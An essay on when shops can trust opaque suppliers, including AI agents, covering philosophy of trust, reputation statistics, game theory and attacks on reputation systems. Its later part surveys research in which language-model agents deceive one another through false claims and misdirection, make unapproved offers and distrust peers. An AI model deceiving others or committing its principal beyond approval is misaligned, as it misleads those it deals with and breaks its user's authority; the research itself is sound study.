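On Baier's account, whether the shop can reasonably trust the unexplained supplier depends on how much evidence of goodwill she required. She wrote that reasonable trust needs good grounds for confidence in the other's goodwill, or at least no good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference. After 500 deliveries, the shop has no reason to suspect ill will. But if the supplier is a program that its owner built to fill profitable orders, it is probably indifferent to this particular shop.

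### The argument against trusting opaque agents

A sceptic could turn this last case into a general argument:

1. Trusting an agent requires a belief about its motives.
2. An opaque agent's motives are unknown to those who deal with it.
3. So they cannot trust it and can only rely on it.

The conclusion doesn't follow as it stands, because people can have beliefs about things they don't know. A shopkeeper could wrongly believe that a supplier is fond of her. The sceptic needs to argue that such trust would be unreasonable, because a belief about motives is reasonable only if the truster knows what they are. That requirement is too strong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone can have good evidence for trusting a person who turns out to be untrustworthy.

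### Trust without beliefs about motives

On predictive accounts, trust does not require a belief about motives. Bergstra and Burgess (2006), in *Local and Global Trust Based on the Concept of Promises*, define trust as an agent's expectation, between 0 and 1, that another agent will keep a promise. Each expectation concerns one type of promise, so a shop can trust a supplier's delivery dates but distrust its invoices. The truster must have heard of a promise or be able to infer one. This requirement seems to exclude Kant's neighbours, though Bergstra and Burgess also allow trust in promises an agent has not yet made.

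Hawley rejects the claim too. She thinks it is enough to believe that the other has a commitment and will meet it, whether or not the commitment motivates them. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed agent would prefer any other option to delivering, yet it always delivers. On Hawley's account, a shop can trust this agent to deliver, provided the agent has accepted the order. The philosopher Margaret Urban Walker similarly held that trust is a normative expectation, which people can meet out of goodwill, pride in their role or fear of a penalty.

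Commitment may not always be the right substitute for motive. Andrew Kirton describes a sailor struggling in the water after his ship had sunk. The navy's rescuers had a duty to save officers first, but the sailor trusted them to ignore it because the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats. When the rescuers did their duty, he felt betrayed. A shop may also want something from its supplier that no commitment covers, though it rarely hopes that the supplier will break the rules.

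Baier thought that trusting someone usually means leaving them to look after something we value, with some discretion about how to do it. When a reader suggested that a child sent to post a letter has no discretion, she replied that the authorities in Washington had sealed the mailboxes on Inauguration Day, so even this child might have had to make a decision. She also described a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple, and who may mean well but was not entrusted with decorating it.

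Faulkner describes a case in which doing the right thing looks like a refusal. A thirsty traveller asks for water from the well in front of a house. The owner says no and goes indoors, and the traveller thinks badly of him. But dead livestock have poisoned the well, and the owner has gone to fetch clean water from a tank. Similarly, a supplier could refuse to ship tents that it has just found to be flammable. A shop that knew only how often the supplier filled orders would count the refusal as a failure.

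A shop can trust a supplier to deliver 100 tents to its dock by Friday without any view about the supplier's motives. It is much harder to trust the supplier to use its judgement when the dock is shut, unless the shop has some idea of what the supplier is trying to achieve.

### Reasonable guesses about motives

People don't have direct access to each other's motives either, but they ask strangers for directions and fall asleep next to them on trains. Their judgements about strangers can be reasonable as long as those judgements are defeasible, meaning that new evidence could overturn them. Bernard Williams listed four motives for cooperating: fear of sanctions, particular self-interest, a belief that cooperation is good, and a belief that friendly relations are good. People can presume that a stranger has some mixture of these.

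The sceptic's word "unknown" is therefore ambiguous. If it means that the evidence leaves room for doubt, then most people's motives are unknown and the argument would rule out nearly all trust between people. If it means that there is no basis for a reasonable guess, the word may not apply to the supplier. A shop can take Dennett's intentional stance, attribute some goals to the supplier's agent and check whether the predictions based on those goals come true.

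The most useful evidence comes from situations in which different motives would lead to different actions. Suppose the shop mistakenly pays $9,900 for a $9,000 order, and the agent has every reason to think nobody will notice. An agent that wanted only this week's profit would keep the extra $900. If the agent returns it, it may care about the shop, about honesty or about its firm's reputation, so the shop has learned something about its motives but still cannot be sure of goodwill.

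Anyone who draws such an inference must assume that the agent is at least roughly rational, because the reversed agent would return the money too. This is a bigger assumption about a new kind of program than about a person. The motives of the firm behind the program are easier to guess, because its owners presumably want customers and fear lawsuits. A shop may therefore have a defensible belief about why the firm will make sure the tents arrive, but only a tentative one about the program that accepted the order.

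### Reliance needs grounds too

The sceptic accepts that the shop can rely on an opaque agent even if it cannot trust the agent. But if the shop knows too little about the agent, relying on it is unreasonable too. Faulkner illustrates this with the Trust Game, an experiment in which an investor has £100 and can send any part of it to a trustee. The amount sent is quadrupled, and the trustee chooses how much to send back. If the investor sends everything and the trustee returns half, each ends up with £200.

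An investor who sends the full £100 expects to get back £200 × p, where p is the chance that the trustee will share equally rather than keep everything. Sending the money pays on average only if p is more than ½. If the two will never meet again and the investor knows nothing about the trustee except that people generally prefer more money to less, there seems to be no reason to put p that high.

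Hardin's answer works only if the game continues, because otherwise the trustee has no future rounds to lose. David Gauthier tried to show that cooperation is rational even in a single round. He argued that people who are disposed to cooperate on fair terms do better overall, because others exclude those they recognise as cheats. But a cheat who can pass for a fair player does better still. Faulkner compares investors with blue jays, which avoid monarch butterflies because they are bad to eat, and so also avoid the edible viceroys that look like them. How common such mimics become depends on how the population evolves. An investor therefore can't tell by reasoning alone whether most trustees are fair, and needs evidence about the population.

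Philip Pettit suggested another motive for the trustee to return money. Nearly everyone wants to be well thought of, and an investor who sends money shows a good opinion of the trustee, which the trustee will want to keep. Faulkner replies that the trustee may want the £400 more than the investor's good opinion.

His own answer, following Williams, is that a society can sustain trust between strangers only if its members value trustworthiness for its own sake. This would explain why most people cooperate in the Trust Game, even with strangers they will never meet again, and think that trustees ought to return a share. But programs from different makers may not value trustworthiness in this way. A shop dealing with one of them for the first time would do better to change the incentives, either by splitting the order into instalments, so that the supplier has something to lose, or by asking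 for a deposit.

### Can anyone trust an AI system?

The philosopher Mark Ryan argued in 2020 that people can rely on AI but not trust it, because it has no feelings towards them and nobody can hold it responsible for what it does. He accepted that AI can meet the conditions of purely predictive accounts of trust, but he thought those accounts described reliance. C. Thi Nguyen, by contrast, holds that to trust something is to stop questioning it, so a climber can trust a rope.

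In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis observes that engineers trust traditional systems because of evidence such as formal proofs, tests and known operating limits. AI systems, however, learn from data, and their behaviour comes from the interaction of millions of parameters. He criticises current evaluations for judging whether an AI agent is trustworthy mainly by what it does. In his view, trustworthy agency also requires intentional action and the ability to understand and take account of the norms that apply. Accountability for the agent's actions is a separate question about institutions. He concludes that people and current AI systems meet these conditions differently, which is more cautious than saying that nobody can trust an AI system.

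Accountability is a separate question, because the firm can owe the shop a refund whether or not its agent understood anything. On Hawley's account, the shop can also trust the firm, because the firm has a commitment. But Hawley had doubts about this, and argued in 2017 that we can make sense of most of our dealings with groups without distinguishing trust from reliance. If she was right, the distinction may matter even less for the programs that firms use.

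Customers can partly tell whether an agent understands norms. Suppose a supplier's agent must deliver by Friday and learns that the dock will be closed that day for a holiday. An agent that understands the purpose of the deadline will offer to deliver on Thursday, while one that only matches dates may have the tents left outside a locked gate on Friday. Several unfamiliar cases like this would give the shop better evidence than another hundred routine deliveries, though an agent could still pass by imitating other suppliers. Sifakis also sees certification as a basis for trust, since it signals that someone has evaluated the agent against established standards. The shop would learn most from a certificate about the kinds of situation that the evaluation included.

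### What difference it makes to the shop

The shop can decide whether to place a backup order without deciding whether its attitude to the supplier counts as trust. Jon Elster described trust as refraining from precautions, but a shop with enough to lose should pay for a backup even if it thinks highly of the supplier.

A shop that buys a backup does not necessarily distrust its supplier. Jason D'Cruz makes a similar point about a financier who insures himself against borrowers' defaults. The financier believes that the borrowers have a commitment to repay but does not rely on them to do so. On Hawley's account this amounts to distrust, which D'Cruz finds implausible. Kelsall (2024), in *Towards a Non-Reliance Commitment Account of Trust*, denies that trust is a form of reliance. On that view, the shop could trust its supplier and still buy the backup.

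The distinction matters more after a failure. If Kant had stayed in bed, his neighbours would have needed a more reliable way to tell the time. A shop whose tents don't arrive can also revise its forecast, but it can demand an explanation and a refund as well, because the supplier accepted the order. Hawley noted that Judas betrayed Jesus even though Jesus expected it and so cannot have trusted him. A shop can likewise have a legitimate complaint against a supplier it never trusted.

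Motives become important again when the shop decides how much to leave to the supplier's judgement. It might let a supplier with a good record choose the delivery day, since a bad choice would do little harm and the shop would soon find out. Letting the same supplier substitute other tents is riskier. The supplier might choose tents that suit the shop's customers or those it most wants to get rid of, and a record of punctual deliveries is little evidence of which it would do.

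The shop must also decide whether to let the supplier know that it has no backup. According to Victoria McGeer and Pettit, a truster expects the fact that they are relying on someone to weigh with that person as a reason to come through. Some suppliers might respond in this way, while others would take the chance to neglect the order in favour of a customer who could go elsewhere. Suppose that a supplier normally delivers 90% of the time, and that hearing of the shop's dependence raises this to 96% for the responsive type and lowers it to 60% for the opportunist. If q is the probability that the supplier is responsive, telling it helps only if

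0.96q + 0.60(1 − q) > 0.90,

which means that q must be more than five sixths. A shop with no evidence about how this supplier treats customers who depend on it has little reason to be that confident, and should keep the information to itself.

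## Estimating trust from a record

A shop can base its confidence in a supplier on the supplier's past behaviour. Under Bergstra and Burgess's definition of trust, this means estimating the probability that the supplier will keep each type of promise. If the shop needs more than one promise kept, it has to combine these estimates. For example, a supplier that delivers 90% of orders on time and sends a correct invoice for 90% will do both for only 81% of orders, provided that the two kinds of failure are unrelated.

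Bergstra and Burgess argue that the evidence rarely determines the estimate. Suppose a supplier has kept nine of its ten promises to a shop, and a neighbouring shop reports that the supplier kept half of its promises there. If the neighbour's report covers two promises, the combined record is 10 out of 12, or 83%. If it covers 100, the combined record is 59 out of 110, or 54%. If the first shop doesn't know how many promises the report covers, it has to guess how much weight to give it.

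The shop also has to choose a starting value for a supplier it knows nothing about, and to decide whether to overlook a failure as a bad day or never deal with the supplier again. Bergstra and Burgess say the starting value could be 1, ½ or 0. They call both choices matters of policy, because the record doesn't determine them.

### The beta estimate

In practice, many systems use a standard result from statistics, which Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, applied to online trade. Before the first order, the shop treats every possible rate of promise-keeping, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. Each kept promise then makes the high rates more likely, and each broken one makes the low rates more likely. The result is a curve called a beta distribution, whose average is

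(kept + 1)/(kept + broken + 2).

This amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. A supplier with no record gets an estimate of ½.

Two suppliers that have each kept 90% of their promises can have different estimates:

| Record | Estimate | Range with a 95% chance of containing the true rate | Chance that the true rate is above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 kept, 1 broken | 10/12 ≈ 0.83 | 0.59 to 0.98 | 68% |
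| 90 kept, 10 broken | 91/102 ≈ 0.89 | 0.83 to 0.94 | Over 99% |

A shop might want a single number for how certain an estimate is. *Explaining reputation assessments* (2020) describes a system, TRAVOS, that uses the share of the curve close to its average. The share within five percentage points of the average is about 35% for the shorter record and about 90% for the longer one.

Bergstra and Burgess's point about policy matters most for short records. An optimistic shop might add two imaginary successes to the record instead of one success and one failure, while a pessimistic shop might add two failures. After nine kept promises and one broken, the optimistic shop would estimate 92% and the pessimistic shop 75%. After 90 kept and 10 broken, they would estimate 90% and 88%.

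### Borrowing evidence from other promises

A shop with no record of a supplier's deliveries might base its initial trust on the supplier's record of sending correct invoices. Bergstra and Burgess allow this, although they admit that anyone could question whether it is rational.

Xia and Wang (2026) examined the published results of 14 AI agents on 168 tasks involving seven apps in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* Phone tasks, payments and playing music each had a different best agent. The best agent overall succeeded on 48.8% of tasks, and choosing the best agent for each app would have raised this to 54.2%. The gain was modest partly because agents that did well with one app tended to do well with others.

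When an agent has few results for a task, this correlation makes it reasonable to use evidence from related tasks, but Xia and Wang showed that an attacker can exploit this. Their method takes a weighted average of an agent's success rates, giving related tasks a weight of only 0.1. If the agent has no results for the task itself, the average contains only the related tasks, so the weight cancels out. In their simulation, an attacker with a perfect record at taking notes and no record at phone tasks got the phone tasks, which it could not do, and it needed only one fabricated success to get them.

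Xia and Wang stopped this attack by not borrowing evidence for an agent that had never attempted the task, though an attacker could get round the rule with some effort. The beta estimate is also harder to manipulate, because the two imaginary results don't cancel. One borrowed success with a weight of 0.1 would raise it only from 0.50 to 1.1/2.1, or about 0.52.

### When the estimate is high enough

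Suppose the shop pays a supplier $40 in advance for a tent that it can resell for $50. It gains $10 if the tent arrives and loses $40 if it does not. If p is the chance of delivery, the shop gains on average

10p − 40(1 − p),

which is positive when p is more than 0.8. In general, relying on the supplier pays when

p > loss/(gain + loss).

Both suppliers in the table pass this test. The shop can expect to make about $1.67 per tent from the one with the short record and $4.61 from the other. The rule assumes that the shop would otherwise earn nothing. If the shop could make a guaranteed $2 by using the money elsewhere, it should turn down the supplier with the short record.

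For a single tent, the shop can decide using only its estimate of the supplier's true rate, because the average gain doesn't depend on how uncertain that estimate is. The uncertainty does matter for a year-long contract. There is a 32% chance that the supplier with the short record has a true rate below 80%, so the shop might place a few more small orders before signing.

A new supplier passes the test after only four deliveries without a failure, since (4 + 1)/(4 + 2) is about 0.83. If the shop stood to lose $990 for the same gain of $10, the threshold would be 0.99 and the supplier would need 99 such deliveries.

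Even 100 successes without a failure leave room for doubt. A supplier that fails at a rate f has a (1 − f)¹⁰⁰ chance of completing 100 orders successfully. Setting this equal to 5% gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

The shop can therefore rule out a failure rate above about 3% with 95% confidence, but not one just below it. The beta estimate for this supplier is 101/102, or about 0.99, and at that rate the shop gains about 20 cents on average by risking the $990. But if the supplier fails 3% of the time, the shop will lose $20 on average.

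### When the future is unlike the past

These calculations assume that future orders resemble past ones. Burgess notes that statistical estimates generally treat behaviour as if it did not depend on time. If the stakes or the agent change, even a long record may predict behaviour poorly.

Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had earned by rating each other and making some honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just in time. One response is to weight each result by the value of the transaction. If a $9,000 order counts as one, a hundred successful $90 orders together also count as one, and the estimated chance that the next $9,000 order will succeed is only 2/3. This adjustment is crude, since a supplier might handle large orders with more care, but it makes a reputation more expensive to build.

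An agent's behaviour may also change because its owner has replaced the program. Jøsang and Ismail suggest a forgetting factor, which gives older results less weight. With a factor of 0.9, each result counts 90% as much as the one after it. Suppose a supplier makes 500 deliveries without a failure, changes its model and then fails five times in a row. Without forgetting, the shop's estimate would still be 501/507, or 99%. With a factor of 0.9, it would be about 58%.

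Forgetting prevents the shop from ever becoming very confident. With this factor, even an endless run of successes has a total weight of 10, so the estimate cannot exceed 11/12, or about 92%. Forgetting also does not help with the first order after the change. The shop would have to learn of the new model some other way, and a trial order might mislead it if the agent can recognise a test.

A good record can make a change in an agent's behavior harder to notice. Burgess describes trust as a matter of how closely one agent watches another, and *A Quantitative Model Of Trust as a Predictor of Social Group Sizes* (Burgess and Dunbar, 2025) links trust to inattentiveness. A shop that checks only one in ten deliveries from a familiar supplier saves work, but it will take about ten times as many orders to notice that the supplier has started sending too few tents.

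### The value of the next order

A supplier that has always delivered may have done so only because it wanted more orders. Jøsang and Ismail call the influence of expected future dealings on present ones the "shadow of the future", a phrase from the political scientist Robert Axelrod. The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how strong this influence must be to sustain cooperation.

Suppose the shop and the supplier can each keep or break their side of a deal. They get 3 each if both keep it and 1 each if both break it. If only one breaks it, that one gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single deal, each does better by breaking it, whatever the other does.

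Now suppose that they deal repeatedly, and that after any cheating both cheat forever. Let δ, the discount factor, be how much a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now. It is lower if there may not be a next round. A supplier that always cooperates gets

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

One that cheats now gets 5, followed by 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if

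3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, so δ ≥ 0.5.

If there is a 90% chance of another order and the supplier values later profits as highly as present ones, δ is 0.9 and the threat works. If the supplier knows that this is the last order, δ is 0 and it gains by cheating. If both sides know in advance which order will be last, they expect cheating on that order, so they have no future cooperation to protect in the order before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier order.

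An unusually large order can also make cheating worthwhile. When δ is 0.9, a supplier that cheats loses 2 in each later round, worth 18 in total. Ordinarily it gains only 2 by cheating, so it delivers. If it could gain 20 by cheating on one order, it would cheat, however many times it had delivered before.

Permanent retaliation punishes accidents as well as cheating. If a supplier's lorries break down on 3% of orders and the shop cannot tell this from cheating, cooperation will end after about 33 orders on average. The condition δ ≥ 0.5 shows only that cooperation can last once both sides expect it. If each expects the other to cheat every time, neither gains by cooperating.

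### Reputation as a weighted vote

A shop that buys from a supplier only once cannot threaten to withhold later orders, but other shops can if they hear what happened. Bergstra and Burgess define an agent's reputation as an assessment of it that someone communicates to others.

The shop then has to judge the informant as well as the supplier. One policy that Bergstra and Burgess consider is to multiply the two estimates. If the shop trusts a neighbour's reports at 0.8 and the neighbour trusts the supplier at 0.9, the shop's estimate is 0.72. This works badly when the informant is unreliable. If the shop trusts the neighbour's reports at only 0.1, the same praise gives an estimate of 0.09, as if it showed that the supplier was bad. Jøsang and Ismail instead give less weight to reports from less trusted informants, so worthless praise leaves the shop's estimate of an unknown supplier at 0.5.

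When there are many informants, another option is to weight each opinion by the reputation of the agent that gives it. Reputations then depend on one another, so the system has to calculate them all together. Let T_ij be agent i's trust in agent j, and let v_i be agent i's reputation. Bergstra and Burgess look for reputations that satisfy

λv_j = Σ_i T_ij v_i

for every agent j, with the largest possible λ. In mathematical terms, these reputations form the principal eigenvector of the trust graph. A computer can usually find them by giving everyone an equal vote, using the totals as the weights for a new vote, and repeating this until the proportions settle.

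Their example has eight agents that rate one another on paying bills. Only three receive any ratings:

| | Agent 6 | Agent 7 | Agent 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 6's trust in | – | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Agent 7's trust in | 0.5 | – | 0.8 |
| Agent 8's trust in | 0.2 | 0.3 | – |
| Reputation | 0.55 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

The weighted votes for agent 8 add up to 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.96. The same calculation gives 0.63 for agent 7 and about 0.53 for agent 6. Dividing all three by 0.96 gives roughly the reputations in the table. The other five agents also rate agents 6 and 7, but their votes have zero weight because nobody has rated those five.

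The method determines only the ratios between reputations, and Bergstra and Burgess set the highest to 1. Agent 8 can therefore have a reputation of 1.00 without being certain to pay, and both of its raters trust it at only 0.8. A shop can use these scores to choose between suppliers, but it cannot compare them with a threshold such as 0.8.

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, applied a similar vote to file-sharing networks. They made each member's votes add up to 1, so nobody could gain influence by handing out enormous ratings. They also assumed that members who provide genuine files are likely to rate others honestly. This is less plausible in a market, where a supplier that always delivers can still profit by giving its rivals bad ratings.

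### False identities, fresh starts and collusion

Any vote is vulnerable to a Sybil attack, in which someone creates false identities to vote many times. Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* that such attacks are always possible without a central authority to certify identities, except under unrealistic assumptions.

Xia and Wang cite a proof by Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman that no symmetric reputation system can prevent every profitable Sybil attack. A system is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, not on who the agents are. An attacker could copy an entire market, with false shops that rate false suppliers just as the real shops rate the real ones. A symmetric system would have to score the best false supplier as highly as the best real one.

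According to *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Cheng and Friedman also showed that some asymmetric systems can resist these attacks. Kamvar and colleagues made their system asymmetric by giving extra weight to a few members the designers already trusted. In their simulations, this sharply reduced bad downloads even when up to 70% of members were conspiring. But the designers had to make sure none of the chosen members was part of the conspiracy.

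In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ERC-8004, a real reputation system for AI agents. Anyone can use it to register or rate an agent on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. On each of the three blockchains they examined, they classed between 59% and 91% of reviewers as coordinated false identities, and at least 98.7% of ratings came with no evidence of a payment or a task. The system blocks owners from rating their own agents, but they can get around this by opening another account.

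The registry can average ratings without limiting their size, so a single rating can change an agent's score to almost any value. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9. One more rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its score to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would prevent this, but the typical agent would still need only one more top rating to reach 90. On the cheapest blockchain, such a rating cost about a quarter of a cent. The system's designers expected others to build services that filter the ratings, but Xiong and colleagues found that filtering did not yet solve these problems.

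*AgentValve* (2026) points out that a shop that turns such a score directly into a payment has no limit on what it could lose. The shop can instead trace links outwards from agents it already trusts and limit how much trust each link can carry. An attacker can then create any number of false suppliers behind one link without increasing the trust that link can carry.

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) built ratings of this kind from 66 million payments between AI agents and the services they used. In simulated attacks, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of what the targeted buyers had spent, and was about 23 times harder than under a standard method that compares buyers' choices. But the average payment was only nine cents, so 20% of a small buyer's spending might not deter anyone. An honest newcomer with no links to agents the shop trusts also has trouble getting a rating.

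Newcomers face a similar problem when agents can easily abandon a name with a bad record. A supplier that has kept two promises and broken eight has a beta estimate of 0.25. It can raise this to 0.5 by registering under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, found that extensive cooperation is still possible if newcomers accept poor treatment at first. This removes the reward for starting again, but it also subjects honest newcomers to poor treatment.

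Agents can collude without using false identities. Two real suppliers can praise each other, and a shop may give a good rating because it wants one in return. *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce* cites a study of early eBay ratings that found that almost all were positive, with signs that buyers and sellers returned favours and retaliated. In *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments*, Jurca and Faltings studied ways to pay raters based on how their reports compare with those of other buyers, so that groups who agree to lie lose money.

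Honest criticism can also get lost when language models summarise ratings, because the models tend to give praise too much weight. Reid and colleagues concluded that no reputation system in use adequately protected against either this bias or false identities.

### Arrangements that need less trust

Instead of looking for a more trustworthy supplier, the shop can change the deal so that it has less to lose. Suppose it wants ten tents at $40 each and can resell them for $50 each. If it pays for them all in advance, it stands to gain $100 or lose $400, so it needs an estimate above 0.8. Several arrangements lower this threshold:

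| Arrangement | Gain if the supplier delivers | Loss if it does not | Estimate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $400 in advance | $100 | $400 | 0.80 |
| Buy one tent at a time and stop after a failure | $100 | $40 | 0.29 |
| Pay a third party $10 to hold the money until delivery | $90 | $10 | 0.10 |
| Require a $300 deposit that the shop keeps if the supplier fails | $100 | $100 | 0.50 |
| Pay $30 for a guarantee that refunds the $400 in nine cases out of ten | $70 | $70 on average | 0.50 |

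Buying in stages helps most if some suppliers always deliver and others take the first payment and disappear. The shop then risks only $40 to find out which kind it has. A cheat that delivers nine tents and keeps the last payment still leaves the shop with a profit of $50. But stages don't help if each delivery is equally likely to fail, because the shop faces the same odds every time. They also don't help a shop that needs all ten tents on the same day.

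Holding the money with a third party is called escrow. It also protects the supplier, since the shop has to hand over the money before the tents leave the warehouse. Someone still has to establish whether the tents arrived, and escrow does not compensate the shop for losing a customer if they didn't.

A deposit also changes what the supplier gains by cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma, a supplier that forfeits a deposit of 2 for cheating gets 5 − 2 = 3, the same as for cooperating. Any larger deposit gives it a reason to deliver even in the last round. But the deposit also gives the shop a reason to claim falsely that the tents never came, so a neutral party should hold the deposit and judge the claim.

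A guarantor promises to pay if the supplier fails. Since its own money is at stake, it has a reason to investigate the supplier, and it may have more evidence than any one shop. But if it guarantees many suppliers that use the same port, a strike there could leave it unable to pay.

Escrow and guarantees replace some of the trust in the supplier with trust in an intermediary. Bergstra and Burgess observe that agents that rely on a trusted third party usually know it only by reputation. The shop may still be better off, because an intermediary that handles thousands of deals has a much longer record than most suppliers. If it has settled 10,000 payments without a failure, the calculation that allowed a failure rate of up to 3% after 100 deliveries allows only up to 0.03%. That figure, too, assumes that the intermediary will keep behaving as it has, even when it holds enough money to make disappearing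 worthwhile.

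## How well AI agents' words and records predict their conduct

A shop that buys from a supplier's language-model agent can judge how the agent will handle the next order by what it has done before and what it says about its plans and reasons. The shop can compare the agent's promises with its deliveries, but it can seldom check whether a stated reason is the real one. Researchers can check this in an experiment because they decide what each agent knows.

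### Two agents with the same secret

Taraz and colleagues built Trilemma, a simulated company whose employees let AI agents handle their calendars and Slack messages. Four employees' agents have to staff two tasks by 10 a.m. One task is to launch a new way of ranking search results, which needs a data scientist and Bob, an engineer. The other is to review the company's system for running experiments, which needs a data scientist and Dan, a product manager. Alice and Carol are the only data scientists on the team, so one of them has to work with Bob.

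Both privately refuse to, because of repeated harassment and sexist comments. Each has confided in colleagues outside the team but not in the other. Their agents can read these private messages. They have instructions to handle the staffing without waiting for approval, and not to reveal or hint at anything an employee has shared in private. Dan's agent has instructions to ask anyone who turns down a task for "the actual obstacle".

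If Alice's agent gives the true reason, it betrays her confidence. If it gives no reason, the launch stays unstaffed unless Carol's agent backs down. It could accept the launch for Alice, but then she would have to work with Bob. Its remaining option is to mislead the others, perhaps by saying that she is well prepared for the review. The researchers can tell this is false, because Alice has told a colleague that she is badly underprepared for it and has already worked on two similar launches.

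Taraz and colleagues ran the experiment ten times with each of nine models, using a single model for every agent in a run. Seven of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and came from the DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and Qwen families. The other two were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 70 open-weight runs included 140 agents acting for Alice or Carol. Of these, 135 tried to avoid Bob. The other five gave more weight to their employee's skills and took the launch.

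The researchers counted any systematic attempt to cause a false belief as deception. An agent could deceive by contradicting something it had read (a false claim) or by saying only true things but offering a substitute for its real reason (misdirection). Language models labelled the cases, and people reviewed those the models had labelled deceptive.

Of the 135 agents, 107 were deceptive; 41 made false claims and another 66 misdirected. Most of the other 28 declined to explain themselves. Only eight of the 41 false claims were complete inventions. The rest usually began with something true, such as Alice's recent work, and drew a conclusion that other messages contradicted. Nobody had told the agents to deceive, and they achieved little by it, since only 16 of the 70 runs ended with both tasks staffed.

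Stricter instructions about confidentiality protected the secret but did not make the agents more honest:

| Instruction about confidentiality | Disclosed the wish to avoid Bob | Made a false claim | Misdirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 21% | 38% |
| Do not reveal or hint at private matters | 29% | 29% | 47% |
| A stronger and more specific version | 1% | 28% | 41% |

The columns overlap because some agents disclosed the secret and still gave a misleading reason. The share of agents that did not deceive at all fell from 38% to about 20% when they were given either instruction. Telling them never to lie on Alice's behalf hardly helped. It changed the number that made false claims by two per 100 agents and the number that misdirected by four.

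An observer who knew the secret and took Dennett's intentional stance could have predicted that nearly all the agents would try to avoid Bob. The agents' own explanations were less reliable. Anyone who took an agent's scheduling excuse at face value would have expected it to accept the launch as soon as Bob offered another time.

The agents' offers were not always dependable either. Across all nine models, 31 of 180 agents offered the other data scientist a favour that their own employee had not approved, and one promised access to meetings that Carol herself did not attend. In two runs the agents tossed a coin for the tasks, and in one the loser did not give up its claim to the review.

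### What the design cannot show

These figures come from one scenario, which the researchers designed so that honesty would have a downside, so they do not measure how often AI agents deceive in ordinary work. An agent that protects someone from a harasser may also behave differently from one that hides an empty warehouse.

The 140 agents are also not independent pieces of evidence. Alice's agent responds to Carol's, so one misleading reason may lead to another. If the two agents in a run always behaved alike, 140 agents would provide only as much evidence as 70 independent ones. Because one model played every agent in a run, the experiment shows little about agents from different makers.

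Some agents suspected that they were in a test. According to Taraz and colleagues, this did not stop them from deceiving.

### What agents make of one another

The agents often distrusted one another's explanations. A language model read every agent's reasoning and messages in 82 runs with the strictest confidentiality instruction. It found 187 occasions, spread over 60 of the runs, when an agent concluded or suspected that another was being untruthful. The most common complaint was that someone had misreported what the group had said or agreed. Agents also became suspicious of obstacles that were easy to get round, such as a clash with one proposed meeting time. The model did not check whether the agents were right.

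Working out the hidden reason was harder. In 38 runs of the main experiment, neither Alice's agent nor Carol's clearly revealed the problem with Bob. Bob's agent explicitly considered that problem in eight of these runs and dismissed the idea in six of the eight. It considered the problem in 29 of the 32 runs where one of the other agents did reveal it.

Alice's and Carol's agents found it easier to guess each other's motives. In 62 of the 82 strict runs, at least one of them considered that the other's employee might also be avoiding Bob, usually by reasoning from its own employee's secret. Quine's linguist uses empathy in much the same way. This reasoning worked well here because the two agents had the same model and the same secret. A buyer's agent that imagines itself in a supplier's position may have neither a model nor a secret in common with the supplier.

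*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures trust by how much agents pay to check their teammates' work. Four agents need a four-part password to escape a room, and each can work out one part. An agent can spend one of its four coins to check another part, or it can submit a password. A correct password frees everyone still alive, and a wrong one kills the agent that submitted it. If nobody submits a password in a round, one agent dies at random. Three of the agents run the model under test, and the fourth follows a script that determines when it is right.

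Chen compared agents that remembered earlier games with agents that did not. When the scripted teammate was always right, most models with a memory checked far less:

| Model | Checks per game without memory | Checks per game with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 |
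| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 |

Most of the checks they skipped would have been on copies of themselves, not on the scripted teammate. Even without a memory, GPT-5.1 made only about 7% of its checks on that teammate. The totals therefore measure confidence in the whole team more than in one agent.

If a teammate failed in the first game, GPT-5.1 aimed about 48% of its later checks at that teammate. The two Claude models checked the whole team more than they did when nobody had failed. Claude Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the teammate that had failed after two failures in a row, but only 24% when the two failures were four games apart. A beta estimate would be the same in both cases. With a forgetting factor, the estimate would be lower when the failures were further apart, because one of them was more recent.

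Checking everything did not keep agents safe in this game. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest score in every version, and 99% of its deaths happened because nobody submitted a password. That result depends on the penalty for delay, and checking would do less harm where agents have time to wait. Chen also had only five runs per model with a reliable teammate, and the tasks were simple arithmetic.

Agents do not seem to trust a speaker more for sounding polite. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) tested this in 4,335 replays of games in which players have to work out who is hiding something. Changing a speaker's politeness or range of vocabulary, while keeping the meaning the same, did not change how much the other agents trusted it. The choice of facts can matter more than their wording. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026)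 showed that someone can lead agents to a false conclusion by selecting and arranging true statements. A supplier could hide a shortage from a shop this way without saying anything the shop could prove false.

### Honest in one setting

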